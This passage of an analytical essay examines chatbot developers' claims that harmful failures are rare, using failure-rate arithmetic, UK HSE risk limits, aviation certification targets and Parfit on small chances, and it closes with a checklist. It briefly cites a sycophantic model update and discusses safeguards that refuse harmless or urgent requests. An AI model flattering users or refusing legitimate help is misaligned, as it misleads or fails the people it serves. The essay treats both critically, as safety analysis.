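A comparison of chatbots' failure rates should also account for differences between their users. Suppose two chatbots each fail once in 29,000 emotional conversations and never in any others. If 2.9% of the first chatbot's conversations are emotional, its overall failure rate is one in a million. If half of the second's are emotional, its overall rate is one in 58,000. The second looks about 17 times as dangerous, although it handles emotional conversations equally well. Comparing the chatbots on the same kind of conversation removes this distortion. Even then, the chatbot with the lowest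 failure rate may still be unsafe.

### "The developer took due care"

Common failures are easier to find than rare ones, so a careful developer will usually fix them first. Careful work would therefore produce a low failure rate. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes how quickly the returns from testing and repair diminish. As engineers tested and repaired one military-style command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

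A low failure rate does not show that the developer took due care. The rate may be low only because most people ask the chatbot for recipes and computer code. Due care depends on which failures the developer could foresee and what preventing them would have required.

A developer can't foresee which conversation will go wrong. If it knows the kind of failure and the approximate rate, however, it can foresee about 300 cases a day. A company that defends itself with a measured rate is admitting that it expects the failure to happen again. (It may have measured the rate only after the first public case, in which case the admission applies only from then on.)

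A new kind of failure is harder to foresee. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, but some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. We can judge how careful OpenAI was better by what it knew from those testers than by any failure rate.

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable." One approach HSE describes compares the cost of a safety measure with its benefits, and can deliberately favor safety by rejecting a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and prevents half of the failures:

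| Chatbot | Failures a year | Failures prevented | Cost per failure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million conversations a day, fails 1 in 1 million | 109,500 | 54,750 | $18 |
| 300 million conversations a day, fails 1 in 1 billion | 110 | 55 | $18,000 |
| 300,000 conversations a day, fails 1 in 1 million | 110 | 55 | $18,000 |

Rarity does matter here, since preventing the one-in-a-billion failure costs a thousand times as much per case. But the large and small chatbots with the same one-in-a-million rate have very different costs, because the large developer spreads the $1 million over far more failures. What a developer can reasonably spend depends on the count. A safeguard that would be excessive for a small company can be cheap for a large one. (If the cost of the safeguard grows with the number of conversations, as it would if people reviewed them, the difference shrinks.)

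### "The failure reveals nothing systematic"

This conclusion does not follow from a low rate. One chatbot might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given prompt. Another might fail every time on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. Both would fail 300 times a day in the working example, but the first makes scattered random errors and the second has a flaw that anyone can reproduce. The two chatbots differ in their elicitation probabilities, which are the chances that individual prompts produce the failure.

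Someone who has the full conversation can often tell whether the failure was a rare chance event or one the prompt reliably triggers by resending the conversation to the same version of the model with the same settings. If the prompt always triggers the failure, 20 more attempts will all fail, but if the chance is one in a million, there is a one-in-50,000 chance that any of them will. A company that calls a failure an isolated incident could publish the result of this test at almost no cost.

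Twenty good answers would not prove that the failure was a fluke. A prompt that fails one time in ten has a 12% chance of passing all 20 attempts. With 1,000 good answers, the upper bound on that prompt's failure rate falls to 0.3%, although a slightly different wording might still fail.

The distinction also affects how many failures to expect after the story becomes public. If 100,000 people copy the prompt, the first chatbot will probably produce no failures, and the second will produce 100,000. The second chatbot's failure rate was low only because few people had tried that prompt.

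In ordinary software, rare failures are usually systematic. Littlewood and Strigini attribute software failures to design faults, which can be triggered by specific, non-obvious combinations of events. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, though they were in the program all along. Chatbots also choose words partly at random, so the comparison isn't exact, but a chatbot's rare bad answer can also have a lasting cause.

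### Limits on individual and societal risk

None of this determines whether a particular failure rate is tolerable. Regulators in other fields have had to set numerical limits, and HSE has separate ones for the risk to one person and the risk to society.

HSE divides risks into three regions. It rules out "unacceptable" risks whatever their benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. People may accept "tolerable" risks in return for benefits, provided the risks are properly assessed, kept as low as reasonably practicable and reviewed periodically. "Broadly acceptable" risks are small enough that HSE usually requires no further action, but even these must be reduced where reasonably practicable.

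For an individual member of the public, HSE puts the upper boundary of the broadly acceptable region at a one-in-a-million risk of death per year. Risks become unacceptable above one in 10,000. HSE calls these numbers guidelines, and it did not write them for chatbots. Applying them to a very large user base shows why a limit on individual risk is not enough:

| Yearly risk of death to each user | HSE's boundary | Deaths a year among 100 million users | Deaths a year among 1.2 billion users |
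|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable below this | 100 | 1,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable above this | 10,000 | 120,000 |

A product that killed 1,200 people a year could therefore be at the edge of "broadly acceptable" for each of its users. Few people would accept that total. HSE notes that the average risk to one person may be low while the total across the population is unacceptable, and that a hazard may fall unfairly on vulnerable groups such as the young. It adds that these societal concerns often matter more in practice than the individual limits.

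HSE also considers it intolerable for a single major industrial site to have an estimated risk above one in 5,000 a year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. It based this limit on industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different hazards, such as dam bursts or crowd crushes. A bad chatbot update differs even more, because it could harm people in many countries over several days. These figures therefore don't apply to chatbots, but a developer could still apply separate tests to the risk for one user and the total for everyone.

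These numbers date from 2001, but HSE wrote in 2025 that it had no intention of changing the framework's principles.

### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation's best-known safety number is one in a billion per flight hour, the highest average probability that regulators accept for a system failure that would be catastrophic for an airliner. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces it to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators derived it in three steps:

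1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. About 10% of them came from hazards in the aircraft's systems, so the target for all such accidents together was one in 10 million hours.
3. An aircraft was assumed to have at most 100 different system failures that could be catastrophic. Dividing the target equally among them gave one in a billion hours for each.

Littlewood and Strigini report that this number, extreme as it looks, gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. European guidance, quoted by the training company Sassofia (2024), describes the same category as failures so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of one type.

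The fleet calculation implies about 100 million flight hours in total. The chatbot in the working example holds 100 million conversations in eight hours. At one failure per billion conversations, it would fail about 110 times a year. "One in a billion" is clearly not a safe rate for every technology, although a conversation is not equivalent to a flight hour and a bad reply does not endanger a planeload of people.

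The FAA also warns against relying on the number alone. The original British standard required that no single failure, however improbable, could foreseeably cause a catastrophe, so designers needed a backup. Meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. A chatbot developer that responded to a documented catastrophe with a calculated failure rate would not satisfy that rule.

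### From a tolerable count to a tolerable rate

The same reasoning gives a rule for any product. First decide how many failures are tolerable in a given period, then divide by the exposure:

tolerable rate = tolerable count ÷ exposure

Suppose a developer and its regulator agree that the working example's chatbot may cause at most one catastrophic failure a year on average. With 109.5 billion conversations a year, the tolerable rate is:

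1 ÷ 109,500,000,000 ≈ 9 in a trillion conversations

Even if failures average one a year, the Poisson formula gives a 26% chance of two or more in any given year. If there are ten kinds of catastrophic failure, the rate for each must be lower than the overall limit, about one in 1.1 trillion if they share the total equally. Nicholls makes the same point about industrial plants, where published limits cover all hazards together, so engineers have to set lower targets for each scenario.

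The tolerable failure rate falls as the product grows, so a rate that was good enough at launch can become intolerable even if the model doesn't change. If traffic quadruples, the failure rate per conversation must fall to a quarter of what it was to keep the total at one failure a year.

Arithmetic can't determine how many failures are tolerable. HSE describes its boundaries as the outcome of deliberation and negotiation, reflecting people's values and what is practicable. Nobody has agreed on a limit for chatbots, and a company that calls its failures tolerable is choosing one without saying so.

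### Demonstrating a very low rate

This table uses the rule of three to calculate how many failure-free conversations would support various tolerable rates. The tolerable counts are invented.

| Tolerable count | Tolerable rate per conversation | Failure-free conversations needed | Time at full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a day | 1 in 3 million | 9 million | 43 minutes |
| 1 a week | 1 in 2.1 billion | 6.3 billion | 3 weeks |
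| 1 a year | 1 in 109.5 billion | 328.5 billion | 3 years |

The time needed is three times the average gap between tolerable failures, however busy the chatbot is. More traffic provides more evidence, but it also lowers the tolerable rate by the same factor.

Three years is the best case, because the developer would have to check every conversation and recognize every catastrophe. If it noticed only half of them, it would need six years. The developer would also have to keep the same model throughout, but most developers replace theirs much sooner.

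Littlewood and Strigini found the same limit for software in general. They considered a program that has run for a time *T* without failing, and an observer with no earlier evidence about its reliability. The chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is:

chance of no failure = T ÷ (T + t)

A system that has run for some time without a catastrophe would have an even chance of running that long again without one. After one good year, the odds of a catastrophe in the next year would be even. After three good years, the chance of a fourth is 75%, and reaching 99% would take 99 good years. To have even odds that a flight-control program will run for another billion hours without failing, engineers would first need to watch it run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years with a single copy.

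A developer might instead point to its earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for this case. If *n* products made by the same method have all met their target, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After five successful models, that chance is six in seven, or 86%, so the next model has a 14% chance of missing the target. Even that estimate holds only if the new model resembles the old ones and the developer had some way to know that they met such a demanding target.

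Some software products have proved extremely reliable over years of use, and these results don't rule that out. But it is hard to know beforehand which products will be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They wrote that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that doubts about whether the simulation was realistic and the automatic checks correct then became more important. They also wrote that no single numerical limit applies to all software, because the available evidence differs from system to system.

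They argued that if a safety target is too strict to demonstrate, society can refuse to use the system, use it with limited confidence, or openly accept a less demanding target at first. They called the last choice a social and political decision about acceptable risk. A developer that releases a chatbot to 100 million people and says catastrophic failures are vanishingly rare has usually made this decision alone.

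### Parfit on small chances

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that it is a mistake to ignore very small chances when they could affect very many people or when someone takes them very many times. By contrast, a company that excuses a chatbot failure as a "rare edge case" assumes that failures stop mattering when their rate is low enough.

One of his examples is voting. Suppose a vote has a one-in-100-million chance of deciding a US presidential election, and the better candidate would benefit 200 million Americans. The number of people who would benefit roughly offsets the small chance: the vote's expected benefit is the average benefit per American × 200 million ÷ 100 million, or twice the average benefit. Voting is therefore worthwhile for someone who cares about everyone's welfare if the average benefit is more than half the burden of voting.

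His other example is closer to chatbots. A nuclear reactor has many components, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. An engineer who ignored chances that small would ignore the risk from every component. But with 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each (numbers Parfit does not give), the engineers would run the risk a million times in ten days, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 63%.

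The developer in the working example takes a one-in-a-million risk 300 million times a day. It can't reasonably ignore that risk as a single user can in one conversation, because it decides how the chatbot behaves in every conversation.

Some philosophers defend ignoring sufficiently improbable outcomes. Barrington (2022) explains in *Deontological decision theory* that this practice solves several difficult problems. For example, a moral theory with absolute prohibitions can give little guidance about risky actions unless it ignores very small chances of violating those prohibitions. But applying the rule requires deciding what counts as one action. If each conversation is a separate action, a one-in-a-million failure might fall below the threshold every time. If the action is releasing the chatbot for a year, at least one failure is practically certain, so the rule doesn't excuse it. The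 second description fits the developer's decision better, because that decision is about the release.

Parfit made the related but more disputed claim that effects too small for anyone to notice can also add up to serious wrongs. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with his conclusion but found his main arguments for it highly questionable. That dispute would matter for a chatbot that made each of a billion users very slightly more suspicious of their friends. It does not affect the argument about small chances of serious harm because, as Parfit noted, someone can plausibly deny that an imperceptible benefit is a benefit, but not that a small chance is a chance.

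### The case against demanding zero failures

The best reply to the critic is that no useful technology is free of failures. HSE gives the example of electricity, which carries an annual risk of death of around one in a million and kills some people every year, but saves many more by lighting and heating homes and powering life-support machines. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* calls the risk of harm an inescapable part of life and says society must balance safety against the benefits it would otherwise give up.

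People make mistakes too. Littlewood and Strigini mention proposed surgical robots. Human surgeons are known to fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients, and it might also operate where no surgeon could. Similarly, a chatbot that sometimes gives poor medical advice may still be an improvement for someone who would otherwise ask a worse-informed friend. The comparison needs equal denominators and a realistic alternative. Users who would otherwise have called a trained counselor should be compared with people who called one, and users who would have talked to nobody should be compared with people who got no help. But a chatbot can also repeat one mistake in millions of conversations after a bad update, which no individual counselor can do.

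Trying to eliminate every failure also creates problems for users. Suppose the developer interrupts every conversation flagged by a detector that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. At one failure per million conversations, it would stop 270 of the 300 daily failures, miss the other 30, and interrupt about 300,000 harmless conversations, or about 1,100 for each failure prevented. If the interruption only shows a hotline number, that may be worthwhile. If it refuses to answer someone asking about a drug overdose, the safeguard could itself cause harm.

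These objections defeat a demand for zero failures, which Parfit did not make. He wanted each small chance included at its true size in a calculation of expected benefits, and that calculation can favor releasing the chatbot. The objections do change what the company has to prove. It must now show that the chatbot's benefits outweigh the failures, rather than that the failures are too rare to matter. For general-purpose chatbots, the evidence of benefits consists mostly of reports about how users feel. The company must also show that it could not reasonably have prevented more of the failures, because a product's benefits don't justify harm that a cheap safeguard would have avoided.

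Who benefits also matters. If a chatbot saves time for 100 million people and a few hundred vulnerable users bear nearly all of the risk, a favorable total may still be unfair to them. HSE sets an upper limit on individual risk for this reason, and the limit applies no matter how much everyone else benefits.

### A checklist for claims of rarity

- **Claim:** Which of the five conclusions does the company want people to draw?
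- **Rate:** What counts as a failure, what is the denominator, and which model and dates does the figure cover?
- **Count:** How many failures a day or a year does the rate imply, and how serious are they?
- **Evidence:** How many conversations did someone check, how many failures might they have missed, and what is the upper bound?
- **Distribution:** Do the failures fall mainly on a small or vulnerable group?
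- **Comparison:** What would have happened to the same people without the chatbot, or with a rival?
- **Repetition:** What happens when someone sends the same conversation again?
- **Prevention:** What would it cost to prevent one more failure, including the useful answers lost?
- **Tolerance:** How many failures would be tolerable, who decided that, and is the rate low enough at today's traffic?
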